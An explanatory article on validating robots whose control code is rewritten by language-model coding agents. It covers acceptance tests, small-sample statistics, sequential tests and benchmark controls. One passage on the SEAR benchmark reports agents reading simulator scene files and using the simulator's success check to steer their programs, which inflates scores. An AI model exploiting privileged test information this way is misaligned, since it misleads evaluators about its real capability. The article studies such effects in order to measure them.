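# Testing and validating autonomous systems that modify their own code

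## What self-modifying systems are and what validating them means

A self-modifying system edits the code that controls its own behaviour and then runs the edited code. In robotics this is usually ordinary source code, such as a Python program that finds a cup in a camera image, plans a path for the arm and closes the gripper. The editing is typically done by a coding agent, which is a language model that can read files, write code and run it. Engineers know how to test a robot whose software stays the same between tests, but a self-modifying system may no longer be running the program that passed last week's tests. Validation therefore has to cover both the current program and the process that produces its replacement.

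### The modification cycle

*Embodied Turing Machines* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes a robot arm that carried a bowl by its rim and let it slip when the arm moved fast. The failure occurred in work on RoboDojo, a simulated benchmark of 42 two-armed manipulation tasks. One line of code fixed it by limiting the carrying speed for objects held by the rim. The paper describes its general procedure for changing code separately and does not follow this repair through it, but a repair of this kind would go as follows.

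The current program runs on practice layouts, which are arrangements of objects that the coding agent may study freely. At every step the program logs its state, such as the measured position of each object, the opening of the gripper, the stage of the task and the number of retries. After a failure, the agent (here Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model) uses the log to trace the fault to a variable or rule. It then proposes a change to its own copy of the code as a diff, a list of lines to add and remove. Two checks that take little compute come before any simulation. The first runs the task code against a purely numerical scene to confirm that each stage reaches its target state. The second is a geometric check for collisions and for positions that the arm cannot reach.

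What remains is the acceptance test, the procedure that decides whether to keep the change. The new program runs on a second set of layouts, and it replaces the old one only if

J(new) ≥ J(old) + ε

where J is the number of successful runs on those layouts and ε is a safety margin. Repeated runs of an unchanged program differed by one to three successes, so Hu and colleagues set the margin at four. If the old program succeeds 30 times, the new one has to succeed at least 34 times. A program that clears this bar becomes the base for all later changes; otherwise the old code stays, and the agent moves on to another idea. Rejection is the normal outcome. Of 36 variants that Hu and colleagues measured against their immediate predecessors, few helped.

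Other groups divide the work differently. In *Learning to Compose* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026), an agent that proposes a change must also name the type of failure, the component to repair and the tests that would show whether the repair works. The system also archives rejected changes. In *RoboRSI* (2026), one agent diagnoses the failure and writes the patch. A second agent decides whether to admit the patch and may rewrite it first.

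The "self" in "self-modifying" must be defined broadly, because the language model usually runs on a computer outside the robot. *Who Improves the Robot?* (2026) counts an outside process as part of the system if the improvement procedure calls it and it writes into the robot's software. By that definition, switching to a different language model changes the system under test even if the robot's code stays the same.

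### Neighbouring kinds of change

Parameter tuning changes a number without changing the program's logic. If the carrying program had already contained a speed setting for rim grasps, lowering it would have been tuning, but adding a line that ties speed to the type of grasp creates a new rule. The difference is small, but it matters for testing because a tester can test a known setting across its full range but has no list of the rules an agent might write.

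Retraining changes the weights of a neural network. Many robots run on a vision-language-action model, a network that turns camera images and an instruction directly into movements, and improving one takes new data and a new training run. Nobody can read the difference between two sets of weights the way a programmer reads a one-line diff. Retraining can also have large side effects. Hu and colleagues cite an experiment in which one such model's average score fell from 86.9 to 31.4 after training on five real-world tasks in sequence. Edits to shared code can do similar damage, so much of the reasoning about tests applies to both kinds of change.

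A drone that switches to its landing routine when the battery runs low changes its behaviour without modifying its code. Engineers wrote both routines and could test them before the first flight. *RegenHarness* (2026) describes a robot agent that comes closer to self-modification by revising task templates, routing preferences and recovery policies between missions. Each revision has to pass regression checks, but it changes the agent's configuration rather than its code.

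In older usage, "self-modifying code" means a program that overwrites its own instructions during execution. The IBM SSEC, a computer demonstrated in January 1948, could do this, and later programmers used the technique to save memory or time. A routine might check on its first call whether a file was open, then replace that check with a jump so that later calls skipped it. The programmer planned each of these overwrites, whereas a coding agent may write new code that no person has read.

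Finally, a change has to last to count as self-modification. A robot that misses a grasp and tries again from another angle has corrected itself within one attempt, and Chen and colleagues discard such corrections when the attempt ends. *Self-Evolving Coding Agents* (2026) applies the same requirement to software agents, counting a code edit only if it persists and changes how the agent solves later tasks.

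### Terms

Verification checks whether a program meets its written requirements. For the bowl, one requirement might be that the arm stays below a certain speed whenever the gripper holds a rim. Validation checks whether the system does what its users need where they use it, such as getting bowls to the table unbroken. A program can pass verification and still break bowls if the required speed limit is too high. Machine-learning researchers use "validation" differently. Their "validation set" is the data they use to choose between versions, and Hu and colleagues use their "validation episodes" for the acceptance test.

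A frozen program is a version of the code that neither humans nor agents edit during the test. A trial is one run of that program from one starting situation, and the test oracle is whatever decides whether the trial succeeded. The oracle may be a rule in a simulator or a person watching the robot, as in the physical experiments of Chen and colleagues. A test suite is a set of starting situations and their oracles.

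A repetition is one complete run of the self-modification process from its start, with a new sequence of failures and edits. Five hundred trials of the final program give a good estimate of that program's success rate, but they all come from one repetition, so they don't show whether a second run of the process would have produced a program as good. *SEAR* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for self-improving robot agents, reports both trials and repetitions, with ten trials per task and, for most settings, three repetitions.

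A held-out test uses situations that the system never saw while it was changing its code. In *RoboDx* (2026), for example, the agent that repairs a robot's navigation software never sees the 21 simulated missions used for grading. Performance depends heavily on how much the held-out situations differ from the practised ones. On standard layouts, Hu and colleagues' code succeeded in 76.7% of runs on the layouts used for the acceptance test and 74.9% of runs on held-out ones. On the twelve tasks that test generalisation, it succeeded in 77.3% of runs on standard held-out layouts, but in 54.1% on held-out layouts with new objects, a new room and distracting items.

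The operating domain is the set of conditions in which the system has to work. For a household robot, it might include the kinds of object, the lighting, the layout of the rooms, and people or pets who walk through. Coverage is the share of a defined set of items, such as lines of code or combinations of conditions, that a test suite has exercised. A regression is a loss of performance on something an earlier version could do.

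### Four claims

A success rate in a report on a self-modifying robot can stand behind any of four claims:

1. This program works on these situations.
2. This change made the program better.
3. The process that produces changes improves the system over time.
4. The system is fit for use in its operating domain.

Supporting claim 1 requires a frozen program, a stated set of situations, a test oracle and a count. In the main result from Hu and colleagues, for example, the code succeeded in 70.24% of 6,300 simulated trials, which covered 42 tasks with 150 layouts each. Chen and colleagues measured success the same way on a physical arm, with ten trials per task. Their robot put a bowl on a plate and then a mug in the bowl in all ten trials, but put a mug and a milk carton into one basket in only two of ten. Each figure applies only to the version of the code and the conditions tested.

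Claim 2 requires comparing the new program with the old one, because a high score for the new program does not show that the change helped if the old program would have scored as well on the same layouts. Chen and colleagues therefore run both versions from identical starting states, under the same resource limits, and check the other practice tasks for regressions. Measuring the gain on the same layouts used to accept the change tends to overstate it, because changes that scored well there by luck are more likely to be accepted. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that the true gains from their changes are somewhat lower than the measured ones.

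A long list of accepted changes does not establish claim 3. *What Stops Recursive Self-Improvement in Robotics?* (Wang, 2026) describes a run of 123 improvement rounds in which changes kept passing their tests but the target task never succeeded. Evidence for the claim requires held-out tests of successive versions, several repetitions, and a comparison with the same effort spent without carrying changes forward. For the first of these, Chen and colleagues froze their code at intervals and tested it on ten long simulated tasks that were not used in its development. After 18 iterations, success had risen from zero to 23% with the objects moved, and to 43% with the task specification altered, though some later versions did worse than earlier ones.

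Some papers go beyond claim 3 and aim to show that the process itself gets better at producing improvements. This is the strict meaning of "recursive self-improvement", though many authors use the phrase loosely. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that a final score measures ability at the task, and that detecting a gain in the improver requires measuring how much subsequent learning the revised procedure produces. To test for such a gain, *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) recommends starting the old and new improvers from the same state and comparing how far each one gets. Often the improver never changes. In *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), for example, the robot's code goes through repeated repairs while the agent that writes it keeps the same weights, prompts and tools.

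Claim 4 is the one buyers and regulators care about, and it requires the most evidence. *Trustworthy Autonomy* (Porter, McAnally and colleagues, 2020), a report for the US defence community on testing autonomous systems, lists what testers must identify: the tasks, measurable outcomes for them, the conditions likely to affect those outcomes, and test points that support inferences across those conditions. The last is the hardest because no test suite contains every condition in the operating domain. Testers have to reason from the cases they tried to the cases they did not, and Porter and colleagues argue that they cannot do so if the system's decision-making is opaque to them. Trials also cannot determine how frequent or severe a failure is acceptable, so someone has to decide that.

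The bowl example shows how much these claims differ. The speed limit worked in simulation, but Hu and colleagues state that carrying speeds and grip widths would need to be tuned again on a real robot. The line of code that solved the problem is therefore one of the first things to doubt in a real kitchen. Either of claims 3 and 4 can also be true without the other. A system that climbs from zero to 43% has improved a great deal but is still unfit for most uses, while a system that never improves may have been fit for use from the start.

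### From self-adaptive software to the robots of 2026

Software could adjust itself before language models began writing the adjustments. From the 1980s, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber published designs for systems that could alter their own learning algorithm and kept a modification only if it proved useful by a measure the user had supplied. In the early 2000s, IBM promoted "autonomic computing", in which software monitors itself, analyses the readings, plans a response and carries it out. That loop resembles the modification cycle, but engineers had prepared most of the responses in advance, such as restarting a server.

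Language models made new code easy to produce. Voyager (2023) built a library of skills for the video game Minecraft. The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) went further, rewriting the agent's own code and testing each rewrite empirically. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (2026) describes how it kept an archive of diverse versions so that changes could continue along several lines. Wang names these two as forerunners of the robot systems of 2026, including RHO, which optimises whole repositories of robot code; ASPIRE, which builds a library of skills from diagnosed failures; and ENPIRE, in which coding agents improve the control of real robots.

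Hu et al. and Chen et al. both freeze their code before the final test. Zhu, Dorigo and Heinrich (2025), in *Online automatic code generation for robot swarms*, let theirs change during a mission. Their swarm has to move forward in a square formation and starts with no code for avoiding obstacles. One robot acts as a temporary leader and gathers the others' sensor readings. When the swarm has been stuck for long enough, the leader sends a language model a description of the robots and the mission, the positions of everything it can detect, and a general request for better code. The leader installs the program it gets back and sends it to its neighbours, which pass it on. The published algorithm includes no test of the new code before the robots run it.

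The swarm completed its mission in 17 of 20 simulated runs with 34 robots and 15 obstacles, and Zhu and colleagues also gave one demonstration with six real robots. Each simulated run began without avoidance code and obtained its own new program, so the 85% success rate describes the repeated process of requesting code rather than any single program. In the three failed runs, the new code had removed the leader's mechanism for detecting stuck robots, and some robots stayed behind while the rest finished. This regression also prevented further repair, because the swarm must detect a problem before it can request help. Zhu and colleagues suggest a stricter separation between code that may change and code that may not.

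*Auto-HSI* (Nazzari, Cerisara and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up from the same laboratory, describes a system that checks new code before the robots run it. A person steers a swarm with hand gestures and can ask in ordinary language for a change to its responses during operation, which the paper demonstrates in simulation. The software confirms that each new fragment of code is valid and compiles, and it saves a snapshot of the registry that holds the generated code. If a robot later reports an error while running the code, the server automatically requests a repair from the language model. These safeguards catch code that cannot run, but they do not test the new behaviour before the robots carry it out.

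## How much a small number of trials can show

Trials on a physical robot are slow because a person usually has to put everything back in place after each one. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (Snyder, Hancock and colleagues, 2025) puts the usual number at 10 to 60 per setting. With so few trials, luck can strongly affect the results. For example, a program that fails one time in five has about an 11% chance of completing ten trials without a failure.

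### From a count to a range

Statisticians describe repeated trials with the binomial model. It assumes that a frozen program has a fixed probability p of succeeding, and that the outcome of one trial does not affect the next. The probability of exactly k successes in n trials is then

P(k) = C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to arrange k successes among n trials. The value of p depends on the situations as well as on the program. *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators* (2025) defines it as an average over a distribution of real environments, each with its own objects, lighting and positions. The same robot therefore has one p for tidy kitchens and another for cluttered ones.

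The tester knows the number of successes, k, and the number of trials, n, but not the true success rate, p. A confidence interval is the range of values of p that the result has not ruled out. The probability of ten successes in ten trials is p^10. If p were 0.74, a perfect score would come up about 5% of the time, and for any lower p it would come up less often. The tester can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the success rate is at least about 74%. The 95% refers to the method, which in the long run gives a bound above the true rate at most 5% of the time.

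This bound is exact, because it comes from the binomial formula, and one-sided, because it only limits how bad the program can be. Papers more often give a two-sided interval, which allows a 2.5% chance of error at each end. For ten out of ten, the exact two-sided interval runs from 69% to 100%. Some papers use an approximation instead. *LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) uses the Wilson interval, which gives 72% to 100% for ten out of ten. For eight out of ten, the Wilson interval is 49% to 94%, and the exact interval is wider, at 44% to 97%. For the robot swarm that completed its mission in 17 of 20 simulated runs, the exact interval runs from 62% to 97%.

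Uncertainty about a success rate shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so halving it takes four times as many trials. For a task that succeeds half the time, *RoboLab* (2026), a simulated benchmark, puts the uncertainty at about 30 percentage points either way after ten trials and about 10 points after 100.

When a test produces no failures, an upper bound on the failure rate is easy to calculate. If the failure rate is f, the probability of n clean trials is (1 − f)^n. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for f gives an upper bound of roughly 3/n at 95% confidence. The bound is about 1% after 300 clean trials, and lowering it to 1 in 1,000 takes about 3,000 clean trials. If one trial fails, the same bound requires about 4,700 trials. At five minutes per trial, 3,000 trials would take one robot about ten days of continuous running.

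### Did the change help?

Comparing two programs is harder than measuring one because luck affects both scores. Fisher's exact test is suited to small counts. It holds the total number of successes fixed and calculates the probability that chance alone would divide them at least as unevenly as the experiment did. This probability is the p-value, and researchers conventionally call a difference significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

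*RoboRSI* reports a repair to the code of a simulated robot that had to press a bell. The robot's code stopped it from acting when the bell appeared too close to the lower edge of the camera image. An agent relaxed this rule and changed some of the recovery logic. Each version then ran once from each of three starting states. The old code succeeded once and the new code three times. If the changes had no effect, the four successes would be equally likely to fall in any of the 15 possible sets of four runs. Six of those sets give one version three successes and the other only one, so the two-sided p-value is 6/15, or 0.4.

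With only three trials per version, no outcome of this experiment could have been statistically significant at the 0.05 level. Even if one version had failed every trial and the other had succeeded in every trial, the p-value would have been 0.1. With four trials per version, the same split would give a p-value below 0.05. The rule for releasing the new code required at least two successes in three trials, which a program that works half the time would meet half the time.

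The logs provide better evidence than the count. When the researchers replayed the old code on an image recorded during a successful run of the new code, the old code still rejected the bell because the bell's lower edge was at pixel row 239 and the limit was 237. The change removed that fault. From the second starting state, however, both versions got as far as tapping, so that fault cannot explain why only the new version succeeded there. The trial supports the claim that a known fault is gone, but it does not establish that the success rate went up.

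Chen and colleagues ran their ten trials per physical task with Recursia, which improves shared robot code, and with a baseline that stores its lessons in a written document. The table gives exact 95% intervals and p-values calculated from the published counts.

| Comparison | Old code or baseline | New code or Recursia | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|---|
| *RoboRSI*: press a bell (simulated) | 1 of 3 (1–91%) | 3 of 3 (29–100%) | 0.40 |
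| Chen and colleagues: mug and milk carton into one basket | 0 of 10 (0–31%) | 2 of 10 (3–56%) | 0.47 |
| Chen and colleagues: two mugs onto swapped plates | 6 of 10 (26–88%) | 8 of 10 (44–97%) | 0.63 |
| Chen and colleagues: bowl onto plate, then mug into bowl | 2 of 10 (3–56%) | 10 of 10 (69–100%) | 0.0007 |

The bowl result is strong evidence that Recursia did better on that task with that robot. The basket and plate results are compatible with either no difference or a large one. If the true success rates on the plate task were 60% and 80%, an experiment with ten trials per method would find a significant difference only about 6% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 82 trials per method. For true rates of 60% and 70%, *Physical AI* (2026) gives about 356 trials per method.

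Some researchers prefer a Bayesian analysis, which starts from an assumption about p and updates it with the results. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (2024) compares two programs for a pancake task that succeeded in 15 of 18 and 11 of 17 trials. Assuming at the start that every success rate is equally likely, it estimates an 11% probability that the second program is better. Fisher's test gives a p-value of 0.26 for the same counts. The Bayesian figure is closer to what an engineer wants to know, but it depends on the starting assumption, and with so few trials a different assumption could change it enough to matter.

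All of these calculations take for granted that the researchers chose the comparison in advance, rather than picking the best of many candidates.

### When the assumptions fail

The binomial model assumes one program with one success rate. *RoboRSI* describes 104 runs of a physical robot that tidied objects off a floor, but its agents revised the code between runs, and the objects and containers also varied. The paper therefore treats the runs as a record of development. Dividing the number of successful runs by 104 would not give the success rate of any single version of the program.

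The model also needs independent trials. In one experiment by Snyder and colleagues, a robot folded a towel from five starting arrangements, with ten repeats of each. Fifty trials of this kind measure performance on those five arrangements fairly well, but they contain much less information about a sixth. Survey statisticians estimate the loss with the formula

effective n = n / (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

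where m is the number of repeats per arrangement and ρ is the correlation between their outcomes. With ten repeats and a correlation of 0.3, the 50 trials are worth about 14 independent ones. If every repeat of an arrangement came out the same way, they would be worth five.

Trials can also depend on each other through a shared set-up, a shared operator or long continuous operation, as *Physical AI* points out. If someone tests the old code in the morning and the new code in the afternoon, but knocks the camera at lunchtime, any resulting change in performance will look like an effect of the new code. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (2026) describes a protocol that guards against this. The researchers write down the success criteria first and match the starting positions by overlaying camera images. They alternate between programs within one session without letting the operator know which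 is running, and someone who didn't write the criteria scores the results.

An experiment with many trials but few tasks can also mislead, because one task may account for most of the improvement. Chen and colleagues report that average success across three physical tasks rose from 26.7% to 66.7%. Pooling the trials gives 8 successes in 30 against 20 in 30 (p = 0.004). But eight of the twelve additional successes came from the bowl task. Without it, the comparison is 6 in 20 against 10 in 20 (p = 0.33).

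The experiment tested Recursia on only three tasks, which is little evidence about whether it would help on others. The gains were 20, 20 and 80 percentage points. If the tasks are treated as a random sample, the usual 95% interval for the average gain is 40 points plus or minus 86, which includes a large loss. Three numbers are too few for that interval to be reliable, but it gives an idea of how uncertain the gain on a fourth task would be. Running a hundred trials on each of the three tasks would barely reduce this uncertainty. Spending the same effort on more tasks, with fewer trials each, is better for supporting a claim about tasks in general.

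Researchers can also mislead themselves by stopping when the results look good. Imagine a robot that practises until it succeeds ten times in a row, after which its developers report ten out of ten. With a fixed success rate p, the average number of trials before this happens is

(1 − p^10) / ((1 − p) × p^10)

A program that succeeds 80% of the time takes about 42 trials on average to reach ten successes in a row. At 70% it takes about 115 trials, and at 50% about 2,050. Any program with some chance of success will eventually produce such a streak, so the final streak does not support the 74% bound. The developers can fix this by counting every trial, or by freezing the program after the streak and running ten new trials.

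A less obvious version of the same mistake is to run 20 trials, get a p-value of 0.08, then add ten more and test again. Each extra test is another opportunity to get a significant result by chance. Snyder and colleagues simulated this by reapplying Barnard's test, a standard test for comparing two success rates, as results came in. The false positive rate rose above the 5% the test was supposed to guarantee. *AnyRank* (2026), which extends the analysis to ranking several robot programs at once, describes such flexible stopping as a source of many forms of p-hacking, the practice of analysing data until something looks significant.

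### Getting more from each trial

Running both programs from identical starting states can reduce the number of trials an experiment needs. Some starting states are easy for any program and others are nearly impossible, and pairing the runs this way removes that variation from the comparison.

*RoboRSI* tested whether saved routines, which bundle a fixed sequence of steps into one command, helped a simulated robot. The researchers ran the robot twice from each of 600 starting states, once with the routines available and once without. It succeeded both times in 88 pairs and failed both times in 385, so those pairs don't show which version is better. In the remaining 127, the robot succeeded only with the routines 86 times and only without them 41 times. If the routines made no difference, each of those 127 pairs would be equally likely to go either way. McNemar's test, which compares the observed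 split with that expectation, gives a p-value below 0.0001, while an unpaired test on the same totals gives about 0.003. Both tests treat the pairs as independent, although they came from 120 tasks with five starting states each.

The bell experiment also used matching starting states, but analyzing its trials in pairs still doesn't give strong evidence. Only two of its three pairs had different outcomes. Both differences went in the same direction, which would happen by chance half the time, so the paired p-value is 0.5.

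The other change is to use a sequential test, which lets the researcher check the results after every trial and stop early without inflating the rate of false positives. STEP, Snyder and colleagues' method, requires the researcher to choose a maximum number of trials and an acceptable false-positive rate beforehand. It distributes that rate over the planned trials and calculates which scores justify stopping at each point. Sequential tests save trials when the difference is large, but a small difference can still take many trials to detect. In the towel experiment, one version succeeded in 56% of its 50 trials and the other in 92%, and STEP and two competing sequential methods would all have reached a decision after 17 to 23 trials per version. Two publicly available robot models succeeded in 68% and 76% of trials at putting a carrot on a plate, and none of the methods reached a decision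 after 100 trials per model.

A second method, N-SCORE, comes from Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, and works like a series of bets. A sceptic starts with one unit of money and bets that the new program will beat the old one. After each pair of trials, the method updates the money X by the rule

X(new) = X(old) × (1 + ξ × (r₁ − r₀))

where r₁ and r₀ are the scores of the new and old programs, between 0 and 1, and ξ is the share of the money at stake, chosen before the trials. If the new program is no better, the bets are fair or unfavourable, and the chance of ever turning one unit into 20 is at most 1 in 20. A researcher who stops when X reaches 20 therefore has a false-positive rate of at most 5%, however often they looked.

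With ξ fixed at one half, each pair in which only Recursia succeeds multiplies the money by 1.5. On the bowl task, Recursia succeeded in all ten trials and the baseline in two, so there were eight such pairs and two ties, whatever order the successes came in. The money grows to 1.5^8, or about 26, which passes the threshold. On the plate task, the money could not have exceeded about 5 in any order.

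N-SCORE also accepts partial credit, such as the share of subtasks completed. On five simulated tasks with a budget of 2,000 trials, Snyder and colleagues needed 598 trials with partial credit, compared with 1,280 when STEP used only success and failure. However, partial credit measures something slightly different from success, because a robot that gets further through a task on average does not necessarily finish it more often, and some users need the task finished. N-SCORE also requires independent trials drawn from the same conditions, so it does not solve the problem of repeated starting positions.

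### Rare and severe failures

Better designs help detect differences of ten or twenty percentage points, but they help little with very rare, very serious failures, because the 3/n bound soon requires an impossible number of trials.

Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA made this argument about flight-control software in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). Such software may have to fail less than once in a billion hours. By the 3/n rule, demonstrating that with 95% confidence takes three billion hours of operation without failure, or about 340,000 years. Testing a thousand copies at once would still take 340 years. Butler and Finelli also considered workarounds, such as having several teams write the same program and letting the versions vote. If the versions failed independently, their failure probabilities would multiply to a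 tiny number. But experiments had found that separately written programs tend to fail on the same inputs, and confirming independence at such low failure rates would take as much testing as demonstrating the reliability directly.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion using Bayesian methods in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993). If a tester begins with no opinion about the failure rate and then observes t₀ hours without failure, the probability of another t hours without failure is t₀ / (t₀ + t). A system that has worked for 1,000 hours has about an even chance of surviving the next 1,000. To be 99% sure that a system will complete a ten-hour mission, the tester needs 990 hours without failure. Littlewood and Strigini accept that other evidence can strengthen the case, including experience with similar systems, a careful development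 process and mathematical proof, but they argue that none of it is strong enough to close a gap of several orders of magnitude between the reliability that testing can show and the reliability required.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Human drivers in the United States caused about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. Showing with 95% confidence that a self-driving car's rate is no higher would take 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Estimating the car's actual death rate to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet.

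These limits apply to a single version of the software, and a self-modifying system may change its code before it completes even 3,000 trials without a failure. A household robot carrying bowls can be far less reliable than an aircraft, but the acceptable failure rate is much lower when it carries a pan of boiling water past a child. At five minutes per trial, showing that the failure rate is below one in a million would take a single robot more than 28 years. Testers can stage dangerous situations, but they must know how often such situations occur in use to calculate a failure rate from the results.

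Eder, Huang and Peleska (2021), in *Complete Agent-driven Model-based System Testing for Autonomous Systems*, propose avoiding statistics where logic is enough. Their example is the controller of an autonomous freight train. Its inputs include continuous quantities such as position and speed, but its decisions depend only on which of 28 classes the inputs fall into and which of six internal states the controller is in. About 600 test cases are therefore enough to expose every deviation from the specified behaviour, provided the code has no additional states and uses the same decision conditions as the specification. Engineers can check both by analysing the source code. The guarantee covers only the logic of this one component, not how well a sensor detects an obstacle or how the wheels behave on a wet rail. The paper leaves the integrated system to separate tests.

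### What ten trials are good for

Experiments with ten trials can still be useful, because some claims need very little evidence. A single success proves that something is possible. In a recorded demonstration, the robot in *RoboRSI* put away all five objects in one scene and all four in another, with no change to its code in between and no help from a person. This shows that the system can do the job, which one could reasonably have doubted before. It is only weak evidence of how often the system would succeed. Even if these were the only two attempts, they would only support the claim that the success rate is at least 22%, and if the researchers picked them from a longer series, they would not support even that.

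Ten trials are enough to reveal a large effect. In simulation, Chen and colleagues repaired the code for turning on a stove, and success rose from zero out of ten to ten out of ten on each of two sets of starting states. For either set alone, the p-value is about 0.00001. The longer task of turning on the stove and then placing a pan on it stayed at zero out of ten. That result is consistent with a true success rate of up to 26%, but it was enough to show that the stove knob had not been the only obstacle.

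A small number of trials is most informative when it contradicts a general claim. In one physical trial described in *RoboRSI*, the robot picked up a bath pouf and released it outside the bucket. According to the log, the code's check on the release did not match the required final position. That one trial was enough to show that the check could not be trusted to confirm a correct placement. Similarly, a developer who claims that a robot fails only once in 1,000 trials needs about 3,000 trials without a failure to support that rate, but a single failure in the first ten is strong evidence against it. If the claimed rate were true, the chance of seeing any failure in those ten trials would be about 1%.

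## Telling improvement from luck and repeated attempts

The third claim, that the process of making changes improves the system over time, usually rests on a success curve that climbs as the agent keeps working. Such a curve can climb even if the agent learns nothing. For example, an agent might write twenty grasping programs in a row, each with a true success rate of 50%. If its developers give every program ten trials and plot the best score so far, that score will rise by chance alone, averaging 5.0 after the first program, 6.8 after the fifth and 7.9 after the twentieth.

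### Choosing among candidates

A program that succeeds half the time scores 8 or more out of 10 with a probability of 56/1,024, or about 5.5%. With twenty such programs, the chance that at least one of them does so is

1 − (1 − 56/1,024)^20 ≈ 0.675

or about two thirds. The developers will therefore probably end up with a program that scored 8 or better and still fails half the time. If they give it ten fresh trials, they should expect five successes, and the chance of another 8 or better is back to 5.5%.

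Picking the top scorer is still a sensible way to find good programs. If one of the twenty has a true success rate of 80% and the others 50%, the better program finishes alone at the top in about 43% of contests and ties for first in another 26%. But the winner's score is partly luck, so it probably overstates the program's true success rate.

The retest needs new starting positions as well as new trials. Repeating the same ten positions would average out sensor noise and other variation between runs, but a program that won because those positions happened to suit it would keep its advantage. The new set also becomes less useful once developers use it to choose between programs. If they retest five finalists on it and report the best score, that score is too high again because they have made another selection.

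### Five other explanations and their controls

SEAR, the October 2026 benchmark by Wang and colleagues, is built around five reasons why a success rate can rise without the agent retaining anything useful. Its simulated part has 330 tasks in five families. Seven are basic exercises such as lifting a cube (robosuite), and 40 are household tasks (LIBERO). Another 160 are variants of the household tasks with different wording, objects, layouts or goals (LIBERO-PRO), and 18 contain hidden hardware faults (LIBERO-RIG). The other 105 are set in cluttered scenes from RoboLab, which runs in a different simulator.

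Five language models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-sol, each drive a coding agent that writes, runs and revises a robot program. The agent has one hour per task, or two on RoboLab. The model's weights never change, and no language model runs while the finished program controls the robot. Each task's starting states are divided into practice, validation and held-out groups. The agent can use the practice states freely. A separate program, the judge, scores drafts on ten validation states and reports the results to the agent. When time is up, the draft with the best validation score is frozen, and the judge tests it in ten held-out trials.

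The benchmark compares three conditions. In a no-library run, the agent starts every task from scratch. In a library run, it inherits code and written notes from all earlier tasks. In a best-of-three run, it gets three fresh attempts, each with a third of the time and no library, and only the attempt with the best validation score counts. Wang and colleagues repeated most conditions three times per model, building a new library each time.

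| What could raise the success rate | SEAR's control |
|---|---|
| More attempts | Best of three short attempts in the same total time; runs with and without a library |
| Familiar tasks | Held-out starting states, then changed scenes, new tasks and a new simulator |
| Privileged information | A separate judge with starting states and grading code that the agent cannot reach |
| Luck | Three repetitions of the whole process |
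| A larger budget | Equal development time, with logs of tokens, simulator steps and GPU time |

Code that Opus 5 developed on the household tasks succeeded in 94.4% of held-out trials on those tasks but in only 47.7% on the altered versions. In a harder test, the agent could explore new scenes before it received the instructions, and then had one chance to write a program. Its success rate was 33.3% on new tasks in the same simulator and 28.7% in a new simulator, averaged over several pairs of task families. These figures reflect the late instructions as well as the unfamiliar tasks.

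The control for privileged information works less well. In 1,533 of 1,743 RoboLab runs, Opus 5 read the simulator's scene files, which describe the geometry of the objects. The rules allowed this, but a physical robot cannot look up the shape of a cup before grasping it. The programs could also check in the simulator whether the task was complete, and 47% of GPT-5.6-sol's graded RoboLab programs used the result to decide what to do next. Libraries can leak information too. Wang and colleagues checked a library they had planned to use in an experiment where the agent was not supposed to know its instructions, and found that the library matched the instructions of 27 of the 160 LIBERO-PRO tasks. They found no sign in the logs they inspected that agents had reconstructed the held-out layouts, but they could not rule it out.

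Agents given equal development time may use different amounts of computation, because one may use more tokens or simulator steps per hour than another. The comparison also leaves out the time spent building the library. An agent with a library has had up to 207 hours of practice on other tasks before its first RoboLab task, and up to 415 hours before its last. SEAR can therefore show that saved experience helps with the next task, but not that building the library was the best use of that time.

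### One long session or three short ones

Wang and colleagues split the advantage of a library run over three short attempts into two parts:

library − best of three = (no library − best of three) + (library − no library)

Each term is a success rate on held-out trials. The first bracket measures the effect of running one long session instead of three short ones, and the second measures the effect of the inherited library. The RoboLab results, in per cent, were as follows.

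| Model | Median time to first success | Best of three 40-minute attempts | One two-hour session | Two-hour session with library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 58 min | 57.1 | 61.9 | 68.0 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 21 min | 48.5 | 46.9 | 42.4 |
| Kimi-k3 | 88 min | 6.4 | 30.1 | 51.9 |
| Gemini-3.6-flash | 36 min | 21.1 | 18.3 | 20.3 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 59 min | 14.8 | 23.1 | 30.7 on 58 tasks (26.6 without library) |

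One long session beat three short ones for Opus 5, Kimi-k3 and DeepSeek-v4-flash, but not for GPT-5.6-sol or Gemini-3.6-flash. Wang and colleagues attribute this to how long each model takes to succeed for the first time. GPT-5.6-sol and Gemini-3.6-flash usually succeed within 40 minutes, so each short session has a fair chance of producing a working program. The other three models usually run out of time in a short session before they produce one.

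Part of the long session's advantage comes from submitting a program at all. Kimi-k3 did so in 10% of its 40-minute attempts, compared with 68% of its two-hour sessions. Its gain of 23.7 points shows that the agent needs more than 40 minutes, but is weak evidence of how well it learns from failures once it has a working program.

The explanation also does not fit every family. On robosuite, all five models typically succeeded within 14 minutes, well inside a 20-minute attempt, yet the long session still had the better validation score for four of them. Opus 5's held-out scores on robosuite were 93.8% for one long session and 90.0% for the best of three attempts. That gap is smaller than the 7-point standard deviation across repetitions of the long session.

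These comparisons hold the total time fixed. When Wang and colleagues instead ran three full-length sessions and kept the one with the best validation score, success on RoboLab was 15 points higher than for a single session. No code passed between sessions, so the whole gain came from trying three times and choosing the best. This gain is larger than the gain from the library for four of the five models on RoboLab. A developer who compares a robot's first session with the best of three could easily mistake this kind of gain for learning.

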